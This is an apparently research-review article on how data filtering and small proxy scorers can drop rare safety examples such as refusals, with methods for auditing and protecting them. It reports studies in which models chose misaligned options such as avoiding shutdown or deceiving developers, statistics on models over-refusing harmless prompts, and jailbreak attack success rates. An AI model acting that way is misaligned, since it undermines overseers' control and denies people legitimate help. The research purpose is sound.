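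The counts cover whole subsets, which also contain helpful answers to harmless prompts, so the number of refusals lost is unknown. Reddy and colleagues show one removed and one kept refusal from WildJailbreak. The removed one declines a request about illegal pornography in a single sentence. The kept one declines to help organise a dogfight and suggests legal ways to spend time with dogs. The examples removed from this subset were 21% shorter than those kept. The filter may have favoured detailed refusals over stock ones, but one pair and a difference in length are weak evidence.

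The models became harder to attack despite losing so much safety data. The table shows the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by judge | 20% removed by small scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
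| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Multi-turn attacks also succeeded less often against models trained on the small scorer's selection, and over-refusal changed by less than four percentage points for every model. So a dataset can lose about 40% of two safety subsets and still produce a safer model. This is strong evidence against a simple version of premise 5, in which fewer safety examples always mean a less safe model, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary selection, because this scorer screened for unsafe influence, which an ordinary quality filter does not do.

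The benefit also depended on how much data the team removed. For Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as the share removed increased to 20%, then rose to 39.0% at 40%. With the judge, attack success was lowest at 10% removal and reached 43.0% at 40%, worse than with the full dataset. Reddy and colleagues think that filters eventually run out of harmful examples and start removing data that supports safety. The lost refusals could explain the reversal, but the team did not test this by restoring them.

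A small scorer may also suit some safety questions better than others. In a separate test, the team used gradients to look for a link between code with hidden security flaws and the harmful answers that models give after training on it. They tested ordinary Qwen coding models and measured the probability that a flawed example scored higher than a secure one. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did worst at 51%, barely better than chance. The larger models were not good at the task either, scoring 59% with 14 billion parameters and 55% with 32 billion.

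Most of what the small scorer removed from Tulu 3 was ordinary data. Within one set of maths problems, it removed examples containing Python error messages at 1.7 times the usual rate. Within another set, it removed requests to write a simple function at a similarly high rate but kept more of the problems that needed calculus. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply at once, though they stress that these patterns don't establish a cause. Bach and colleagues' finding about short-answer tasks is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, a quality filter could keep every refusal in a dataset and still make the model less safe, because direct answers would make up a larger share of the ordinary examples it kept.

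## Whether the finished model changes and later training repairs it

Premise 5 is that losing these examples changes the finished model and that later training does not repair the change. For pretraining data, developers have a good reply to this premise and to the overall concern. They write safety data separately and add it after selection, so a filter on web text cannot remove it.

Beam's developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, then trained a copy of the pretrained model on separate data about the principles it should follow (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The final model learned from this safety "teacher" and from a second teacher with stronger general skills. Bianchi and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 safety examples made a LLaMA model much less harmful, so a model may not need much safety data.

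The argument that later training repairs the loss fails if pretraining text affects how well that training works, or if the safety data also lack something the filter removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) warns that safety training confined to the later stages may change a model's behaviour without much altering its underlying capabilities. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety into the pretraining text.

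### Filters and the recognition of toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two text collections, C4 and the Pile. They fine-tuned the models on each task before testing them, so any consistent difference between the models had survived fine-tuning.

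Longpre and colleagues tested a filter that removed pages the Perspective classifier rated as toxic. Stricter filtering made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. Models identified toxic text best when the filter was reversed to remove the least toxic pages. The team also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing its web crawl, about a quarter of the data, lowered scores from 88.7 to 85.3 on one set of hate speech written to fool classifiers, and from 90.8 to 90.0 on another test. The team concludes that fine-tuning can reduce such effects, which are small, but not eliminate them.

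Their quality filter had the opposite effect. Like the GPT-3 filter, it favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books. Removing low-scoring pages improved the identification of toxic text by about 2%, and the benefit was still growing when the filter had removed more than half of the data. The models also produced more toxic text. One likely reason is that toxic documents scored higher for quality than other documents, partly because books contain a lot of profanity and sex. These results are some evidence that a quality filter will not leave a model unable to recognise abuse.

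### Toxic text and later control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic pretraining text makes later safety measures work better. They trained some 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, and others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up 5% to 25% of the mixture.

They then tried to reduce toxicity with a prompt asking for respectful answers, steering, ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. Steering finds directions in the model's internal activity that track toxicity and pushes the activity away from them as the model generates text. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text shows how much each treatment reduces general ability.

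| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean / 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean / 10% toxic | Loss, clean / 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
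| Fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, and after every treatment it was less toxic. The results with strong steering somewhat overstate this advantage, because strong steering also did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability. But with weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss.

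The last two rows matter most for whether later training repairs the model, because developers rely on fine-tuning and preference training. Including the 4chan posts in pretraining reduced toxicity by only about two points with fine-tuning, but by 11 points on one test and 17 on the other with DPO. The same later training can therefore work much better or worse depending on the pretraining text.

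Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It represents many concepts as directions in its internal space, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement(i) = largest value of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) and v(j) are directions of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push moves it 0.2 units away from informal speech.

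The team trained tiny networks to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. The largest overlap must then be at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43, and the typical entanglement was around 0.8. A pattern with few training examples was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell towards the average as the team added examples. The team also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from parts of the Olmo models. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one point higher for a model trained on 4chan data, but more parts of that model yielded very accurate classifiers.

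The result doesn't transfer directly to rare text, because a tenth of the training data is not rare, and the benefit under steering shrank when the share of 4chan posts rose above 10%. The 4chan models also trained on more text in total, and the posts differ from C4 in slang as well as toxicity. If the explanation is right, it could also apply to dialect, though the study did not test this. A model trained on little text in a dialect might store it close to toxic speech, since both are informal, and training against toxicity might then suppress the dialect too.

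### Stories about how AI behaves

Fiction about computers can affect how a model behaves, though few developers would think of it as safety data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, a blocklist removed discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This took out 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, and repeats of other documents made up the difference. The last two were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

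The team tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable option and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The added documents covered only the article scenarios, with about 2,800 documents for each scenario and type of behaviour, so a good score on those scenarios might be close to memorisation. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any fine-tuning.

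| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the model safer, which counts against any general rule that filtering harms safety. Adding good examples improved safety much more, and the benefit extended to the textbook scenarios.

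All four models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training, which included about 176,000 safety examples. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. Training on a large safety dataset can therefore leave a problem uncorrected if the dataset's creators weren't targeting it.

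The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI started out more misaligned than the unfiltered model but ended up less misaligned after this later training. This resembles the 4chan result, and it means that testing only the pretrained model may rank two datasets in the wrong order.

The study also offers some support for the reply, because the good examples worked when the team added them late. One model was trained on only 500 million tokens of them, less than 0.1% of its total text, at the very end of pretraining. After the later training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. Developers who know what is missing may therefore be able to restore it with little extra data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found advantages in starting interventions at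 the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through, so the best time is still unclear.

Researchers also disagree about how long such effects last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to show compassion for animals. One version, trained on a few thousand documents, scored 77% on a 26-question test, and another, trained on a similar number of questions and answers, scored 40%. After 2,500 ordinary fine-tuning examples, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both were about 52%. An increase in compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, did survive fine-tuning.

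Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The amount of text may matter too. They used about 5 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many in their main runs. If values from a small set of documents fade this quickly, losing those documents to a filter would make little difference to the finished model, and premise 5 would fail for values that very few documents express.

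These scenarios are simple, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, without the long reinforcement learning that many developers now use, so the size of the gap is uncertain for current models. But they followed a change in pretraining data through fine-tuning and preference training, which few studies do.

### Facts that few documents mention

Some safe behaviour depends on knowing a fact, such as which two medicines are dangerous together. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant pretraining documents. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents were relevant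 and more than 55% when 10,000 were.

Rare facts might simply be harder, so the team also ran an experiment in which they chose questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents from C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that many documents had covered but hardly changed on questions that few had covered, because the original model could seldom answer those anyway.

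This result suggests that if only ten pages describe a drug interaction, a filter that removes all ten may do almost no harm, because the model probably wouldn't have learned the fact from them. A filter that cuts 10,000 pages to ten could do much more harm, even though some pages survive. The text most worth protecting may therefore be moderately rare, common enough for the model to learn from but not so common that plenty would survive the filter. The numbers come from older models, and Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models do better on rare facts, so a current model may need fewer pages.

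They also found that models did much better on rare facts when given a relevant Wikipedia passage. A search tool can therefore repair some of the loss, but only if the model runs a search when one is needed. If a user mentions two medicines while asking about sleep, a model that hasn't learned that the two interact may not look them up.

According to newer work, some of the loss occurs after pretraining. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how preference training can lead models to hedge on obscure questions or refuse harmless ones. Later training can thus make models handle rare subjects worse. Common methods of choosing the next word also exclude improbable words, which may include the correct rare name.

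The survey by Badhe and colleagues also cites findings that models produce more unsafe content in languages with little training text, and that they fail at reasoning problems in African American English that they solve in standard English. Safety training in standard English evidently does not carry over fully to every way of writing. These comparisons don't show how much of the gap is due to filters, because such text was already scarce on the web before filtering.

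### Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

Developers sometimes remove rare text on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

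The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no apparent loss of general ability. They also resisted relearning the knowledge when fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering does not protect against a model that can search for it.

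The filter also caught harmless text. In the last stage of pretraining, the blocklist flagged 9.4% of documents. A small language model then checked the flagged documents and approved nearly half of them. This check used less than 1% as much compute as training.

This durability is good for security, but it makes an accidental loss harder to repair. If training on 300 million tokens about a deliberately removed subject can't fully restore the knowledge, a few thousand safety examples are unlikely to restore medical facts removed by a quality filter. The comparison is imperfect, because an ordinary quality filter would seldom remove a subject so thoroughly. Still, it suggests that premise 5 is more plausible for detailed knowledge than for refusals, which later training can add with relatively few examples.

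In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on medical exams but did as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models.

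That last finding conflicts with the idea that a model must understand harmful material to refuse it. A model may be able to recognize medical questions while knowing very little medicine, and that is enough if it should refuse them all. But to answer a worried parent's question about a safe dose and decline a similar question from someone planning a poisoning, a model probably needs both some medical knowledge and some sense of people's motives.

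### Recognising harm and doing harm

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for biology when other teams had found that filtering toxic text could make fine-tuned models easier to attack. Dangerous biology consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct them. Toxicity is a general tendency, and a model can insult someone by combining ordinary words. Removing insults from its training data therefore leaves it able to produce abuse, but with fewer examples to help it recognise abuse.

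*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes something similar in image generators, which can combine individually safe pictures into unsafe ones. Filtering the training images reduced unsafe output but did not eliminate it, and later fine-tuning undid part of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues' models, by contrast, did not regain dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text.

Whether to keep a document therefore depends on how much the model needs it to recognise danger and how much it could help the model do harm. A laboratory method for making a virus spread more easily is mostly useful for doing harm, and a model can learn to decline requests for it without having read it. A forum post describing how the writer's abusive partner tracks her phone helps a model recognise danger and adds little to what an abuser could do. Many documents do both. Scam emails, for example, could help a model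 write scams as well as warn people about them. But a model that can write a persuasive business letter can already write scams, so removing the emails would mainly make it worse at warning people.

Ordinary quality scores don't address either question. They may keep a well-written laboratory protocol because it reads like an encyclopedia and drop the post about the abusive partner because it is short, personal and informal. An audit by Gururangan and colleagues found such preferences in a real filter, though nobody has measured how often these preferences cause filters to remove text with this kind of safety value.

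### What a small trial would miss

None of these studies used a proxy model to decide which text to discard. The teams removed or added text by topic, source, age, toxicity or general quality, so their results show how losing text can affect a model, but not whether small proxies cause that loss. Longpre and colleagues' quality filter comes closest to ordinary practice.

Two of the studies suggest that testing a data recipe on small models would underestimate the loss in larger ones. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text collected up to different years, then fine-tuned them on five tasks with dated test sets. For each year between the pretraining text and the test, the 1.5-billion-parameter models lost an average of 0.4 points, even after fine-tuning, while the 20-million-parameter models lost less than 0.1. A developer who tested only the small models would conclude that the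 age of the text hardly matters.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Their largest model, trained without medical words and phrases, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the compute, but that effect also grew with model size. If the same holds for text about rare illnesses or in a minority dialect, the filter would do little harm to a small trial model, so the trial model's scores would give little warning of the harm to the target model.

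## Detecting the loss and preventing it

Developers can check for lost examples by inspecting the selected data before the expensive training run or by testing the finished model. Inspecting the data is cheaper and leaves time to fix the selection, but only tests of the model show whether the lost examples mattered.

### Counting what a filter keeps

In a retention audit, the developer labels the rare kinds of example in the pool, runs the selection, and compares the retention rate of each kind with that of the whole pool. Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples includes 300 refusals and the filter keeps a tenth of the pool. A random tenth would contain about 30 refusals, with a standard deviation of:

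√(300 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 5.2

If the filter keeps only 12 refusals, that is about 3.5 standard deviations below the number expected from random selection. Random selection would leave 12 or fewer about once in 11,000 attempts, so the result is strong evidence of a systematic effect, though it doesn't show the cause. To test whether the proxy is too small, the developer would repeat the audit with a larger scorer but the same reference set and cut-off.

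The audit needs enough examples of each kind. If the pool has only 10 refusals, a random tenth of the pool would contain none of them 35% of the time, so losing all 10 would be weak evidence that the filter removes refusals disproportionately. If the filter scores each example separately, a developer could add several hundred known refusals to the pool and count how many the filter keeps.

Labelling errors can hide even a large effect. Suppose a classifier finds all 300 refusals but also flags 1% of the other 99,700 examples. It counts 1,297 "refusals", and a random tenth would contain about 130 of them. If the filter keeps 12 real refusals and a tenth of the false ones, the count is 112, only about 1.7 standard deviations below 130. People therefore need to check a sample of the flagged examples by hand, especially for dialect, where Deas and colleagues found that most of the classifier's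 confident matches were wrong.

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, use a similar audit for fine-tuning data. They label examples by features such as refusal, length and hedging, then divide each feature's share of the selected data by its share of the pool. In the example above, this ratio is 0.4 for refusals. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on between 1% and 25% of about 300,000 examples, chosen at random, by loss, by quality or for diversity. Methods that gave statistically indistinguishable task accuracy produced very different refusal rates, and the mix of features in the selected data predicted the direction of the change. These results support auditing the data before training, but they don't show that selection usually removes refusals, because the direction depended on the score used for selection.

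### Rare failures in the finished model

A benchmark average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 30 of 3,000 test prompts mention two medicines that are dangerous together, and the model misses the danger in half of them. If it passes every other prompt, it still scores 99.5%.

A perfect score also leaves room for failures. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

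p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, so a model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. For the 30 prompts about medicines, the limit is nearly 10%, even if the model gets all of them right.

Detecting a change between two models takes more prompts. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% requires about 23,500 prompts per model. Writing several hundred prompts about each rare kind of request is usually better than enlarging a general test, because a filter that removes one kind of example may cause a large change in how the model handles a narrow set of requests.

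Chance differences between training runs complicate the comparison further. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on chat models fine-tuned three times on the same data, with only the random seed changed. The share of harmful requests that a model complied with differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A developer who trains one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the filter. Zeng and colleagues account for this by measuring each change in units of the variation between seeds under random selection.

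### Testing refusal and over-refusal together

A model that declines every request would pass any test of only harmful prompts. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones with 200 unsafe prompts, most of which differ from a safe one by only a few words. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process, but not how to kill a person.

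The first results show why developers need to test with both safe and unsafe prompts. Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. A test with only safe prompts would have made Mistral's model look excellent, and one with only unsafe prompts would have missed Llama 2's refusals of safe requests.

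*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test, with 80,000 safe prompts, about 1,000 especially hard ones and 600 toxic ones. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). A filter that removes refusals could therefore make a model look both more helpful and less safe, and one that favours refusals could do the opposite.

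Newer models have nearly saturated the older test, XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 6% to 33% of OR-Bench's hard ones. The study also separates a model's own refusals from blocks by a classifier that runs alongside it. Only the model's own refusals can reveal an effect of its training data. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the hard prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

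A single refusal rate can mislead in specialist subjects too. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk and found that three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, and its overall rate would hide this difference.

The two kinds of error also need different measures. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier for harmful content correctly labels a refusal of a harmless question as safe, and so misses over-refusal. The study searches for refusal phrases instead. This can miss polite evasions, so people should also read a sample of the answers.

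### How much the judge's instructions matter

Most safety tests use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected answers from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers using 12 prompts that were worded differently but shared a definition of harm.

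The measured rate of harmful answers about copyright varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the prompt. For DeepSeek V3, the rate over all 400 requests ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Other categories varied much less, by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, 3.5 for cybercrime and 0 for harassment. Copyright answers may be unusually hard to judge because people disagree about whether a close paraphrase causes harm.

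Even a 4-point shift is far larger than the rate of the rare failures developers might be looking for. They should choose one judge prompt before comparing models, then repeat the comparison with several wordings. This makes the comparison more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because the study has no human ratings to show which prompt was right. For rare kinds of request, there may be few enough answers for people to read them all.

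### Giving the selector a second objective

If the reference set contains too few safety prompts, the most direct remedy is to add more. In the earlier worked example, a refusal needed at least 57 safety prompts in a reference set of 1,000 to outrank an ordinary coding example. Adding them takes little work, but someone has to write or find prompts for each kind of behaviour the developer wants to protect.

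Developers can also make safety a separate objective. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, do this with two-level optimisation. Each training example gets a weight, and the method tries to solve two problems, one inside the other:

inner problem: find the model with the lowest weighted loss on the fine-tuning data

outer problem: find the weights for which that model has the lowest loss on a separate safe dataset

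Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the example weights. SEAL instead alternates small steps, updating one copy of the model on both safe and fine-tuning examples and another on fine-tuning examples alone. If the first copy has a higher loss than the second on a fine-tuning example, learning that example probably conflicts with the safe data, so SEAL lowers that example's weight. Developers then rank the fine-tuning examples by weight, keep the top share, and fine-tune the target model on them.

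Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 ordinary instruction examples mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 3 model's answers to those of a model fine-tuned on all the examples. HH contains conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness, and HEx-PHI contains harmful instructions.

| Training data | HH | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
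| Random 80% | 50.8% | 56.3% |
| All data plus safety examples | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| 80% selected by SEAL | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| 80% selected by SEAL plus safety examples | 67.2% | 77.3% |

SEAL improved safety, and adding safety examples improved it further. But the safe dataset consisted of 112,000 ordinary instruction examples rather than a collection of refusals, so the experiment shows that SEAL can remove unsafe data but does not show whether it keeps rare refusals. The main experiments did not measure over-refusal.

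The version of SEAL used in these experiments also saves memory by dropping the second copy of the model. It lowers an example's weight based only on that example's loss, so it might downweight rare examples the model hasn't learned yet along with the unsafe ones.

SEAL takes much longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Training the selector with a 2.8-billion-parameter model took 14 hours, and fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the selected 80% of the data took another 13, compared with 16 for fine-tuning on all the data. Safety improved by 15.7 points with SEAL's 80%, compared with 5.0 with a random 80%. But when Shen and colleagues kept only 20%, random selection improved safety by 15.2 points and SEAL by about 14, so training on less data explained the benefit.

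*Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) tested selectors of this kind by fine-tuning aligned models on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked lowest. A good selector should rank the most damaging examples lowest, so a higher rate of unsafe answers indicates a better selector. The fine-tuned models answered 29% of harmful requests unsafely with random selection, 35% with SEAL and 54% with the paper's own method. That method fine-tunes one model on the pool and another on the pool plus 100 safe refusals, then trains a network to predict how much adding the refusals lowers the loss on each example.

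They also trained the selector with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it to choose data for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training was about six times faster, and the selector kept 78% to 84% of the attack success achieved with the larger model. But random selection also achieves much of that success, and by their numbers the small model kept only about 60% of the larger model's advantage over random selection. The small proxy was useful for this safety task but clearly worse than the large one.

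A fixed safety objective may miss problems that only some training data causes. The method in *Two to Tango* therefore reselects its safety references before each pass through the data. It picks the 10% of the safety pool that the model currently handles worst and that conflicts most with the new task. Its average safety score was at least 5.1 points above that of the best competing method in a comparison that included SEAL. This approach might suit rare refusals, because a refusal that the model starts to forget can become a reference even if the pool contains very few like it.

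### Quotas and protected sets

Developers can also keep the scores but use them differently. Class quotas, such as those in DRoP, guarantee that some examples of each labelled class are kept, but the strongest evidence for them comes from image classes rather than refusals.

Zeng and colleagues propose a softer rule. It adds up the scores of the selected examples and subtracts a penalty for changing the mix of features:

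penalty = ρ × (sum over features of (share in selection − share in pool)²)

A larger ρ pulls the selection closer to the pool's original mix, but squaring the differences weakens the protection for rare kinds. A fall in refusals from 0.3% to 0.12% gives a squared difference of about 0.000003, while a rise in answers containing lists from 40% to 50% gives 0.01, about 3,000 times larger. The rule would therefore correct the change in lists much more strongly. Dividing each difference by the feature's share in the pool would reduce this imbalance, though Zeng and colleagues don't appear to have tested that version on rare kinds.

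The surest protection is to keep some examples out of the competition altogether, as the Olmo 3 team did with its safety datasets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) scores candidate examples and keeps the best, but always adds its whole safe dataset to them. It then controls the balance during training:

total loss = ρ × (loss on safety data) + (1 − ρ) × (loss on medical data)

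With ρ at 0.1, the safety data contributes a tenth of the total weight, whatever its size. A developer can then adjust how strongly the protected examples affect training without deleting any.

A protected set can also cause over-refusal, which Pham and colleagues found increased with the number of safety examples. Keeping all 300 refusals in a selection of 10,000 would raise their share from 0.3% to 3%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on harmful requests together with similar but harmless ones improved safety and limited over-refusal. The protected set should therefore include helpful answers to innocent questions that sound dangerous.

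The set of safety examples need not be large. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models whose internal activity shows a coming refusal while they think, but in which this signal drops sharply just before they answer. Selecting the roughly 700 training examples with the largest drop, from a safety dataset of about 40,000, improved safety about as much as using the whole dataset. This is good evidence that developers can prune safety data heavily if they select examples using a safety-related score. However, this score depends on the target model's own internal activity, so a small proxy might choose different examples.

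### Equal sampling from clusters

Quotas and protected sets only help with kinds that developers can name. Clustering can protect some kinds that nobody has labelled. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, use a small model for this:

1. Fine-tune a 70-million-parameter model on the data and record its loss on every example at several points.
2. Group examples whose losses rise and fall in similar ways.
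3. Draw the same number at random from each group, keeping all of any group that is too small.

If the small model's loss curves resemble the target model's, two examples with similar loss curves provably have similar gradients, so one example can stand in for others in its cluster.

Suppose the developer sorts the 100,000 examples into 100 clusters and draws 100 from each. If the 300 refusals form their own cluster, the sample includes 100 of them, compared with about 30 under random selection. If they share a cluster with 2,700 other short replies, the sample includes only about 10. Equal sampling therefore helps a rare kind of example only when it falls in a small cluster. Stock refusals might end up in a large one, because a small model could learn them at the same rate as any other repeated phrase.

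On MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics examples, models with 410 million parameters did better after training on 30,000 examples selected this way than after training on the full dataset for the same number of steps. The selection also transferred to Phi-2, a model about 40 times larger than the proxy. Trained on 50,000 selected examples, Phi-2 averaged 55.8% on three tests similar to the training data, compared with 55.1% when trained on the full dataset. On three less similar tests, it averaged 57.3%, compared with 57.7% for the full dataset.

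These averages can also hide a loss, and sampling from every cluster evidently doesn't protect every skill. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on half the data, its average on the three similar tests rose from 47.7% to 49.1%, but its score on SimulEq, a test of simultaneous equations, fell from 50.2% to 31.9%.

The method also keeps noise, because a cluster of corrupted answers gets as many places as a cluster of good ones. A developer could remove obviously bad examples first, but filtering them by score would bring back the original problem of losing rare examples. Yang and colleagues tested only mathematics and summaries of medical reports, so the effect on refusals is unknown. Their results do show that a small model can guide selection without using a single ranking to determine which kinds of examples are kept.

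### Making the proxy from the target

If the proxy scores examples wrongly, developers can build one that behaves more like the target. For recipe trials, training the proxy at a very low learning rate helps. For scoring examples, *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces IProX, which makes the proxy by compressing the target.

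A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables called matrices. IProX replaces each matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters, but if the thinner matrices share a side of length 512, they have only 4.2 million between them. Ordinary compression tries to keep the numbers in the matrix as close as possible to the originals. IProX tries to preserve the effect of the matrix on the loss:

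error = average over examples of (δ · E h)²

Here h is the input to that part of the model, E is the change that compression makes to the matrix, and δ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output. Even a large change therefore gets little weight if it hardly affects the loss. A short second stage trains the compressed model to match the target's gradients and output probabilities.

Chen and colleagues used proxy models to select 5% of Dolly's roughly 15,000 instructions and fine-tuned the target models on that subset. The table shows average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and multilingual question answering, with the proxy's size in brackets.

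| Target model | Target scores the data | Ready-made small model | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1 | 47.4 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

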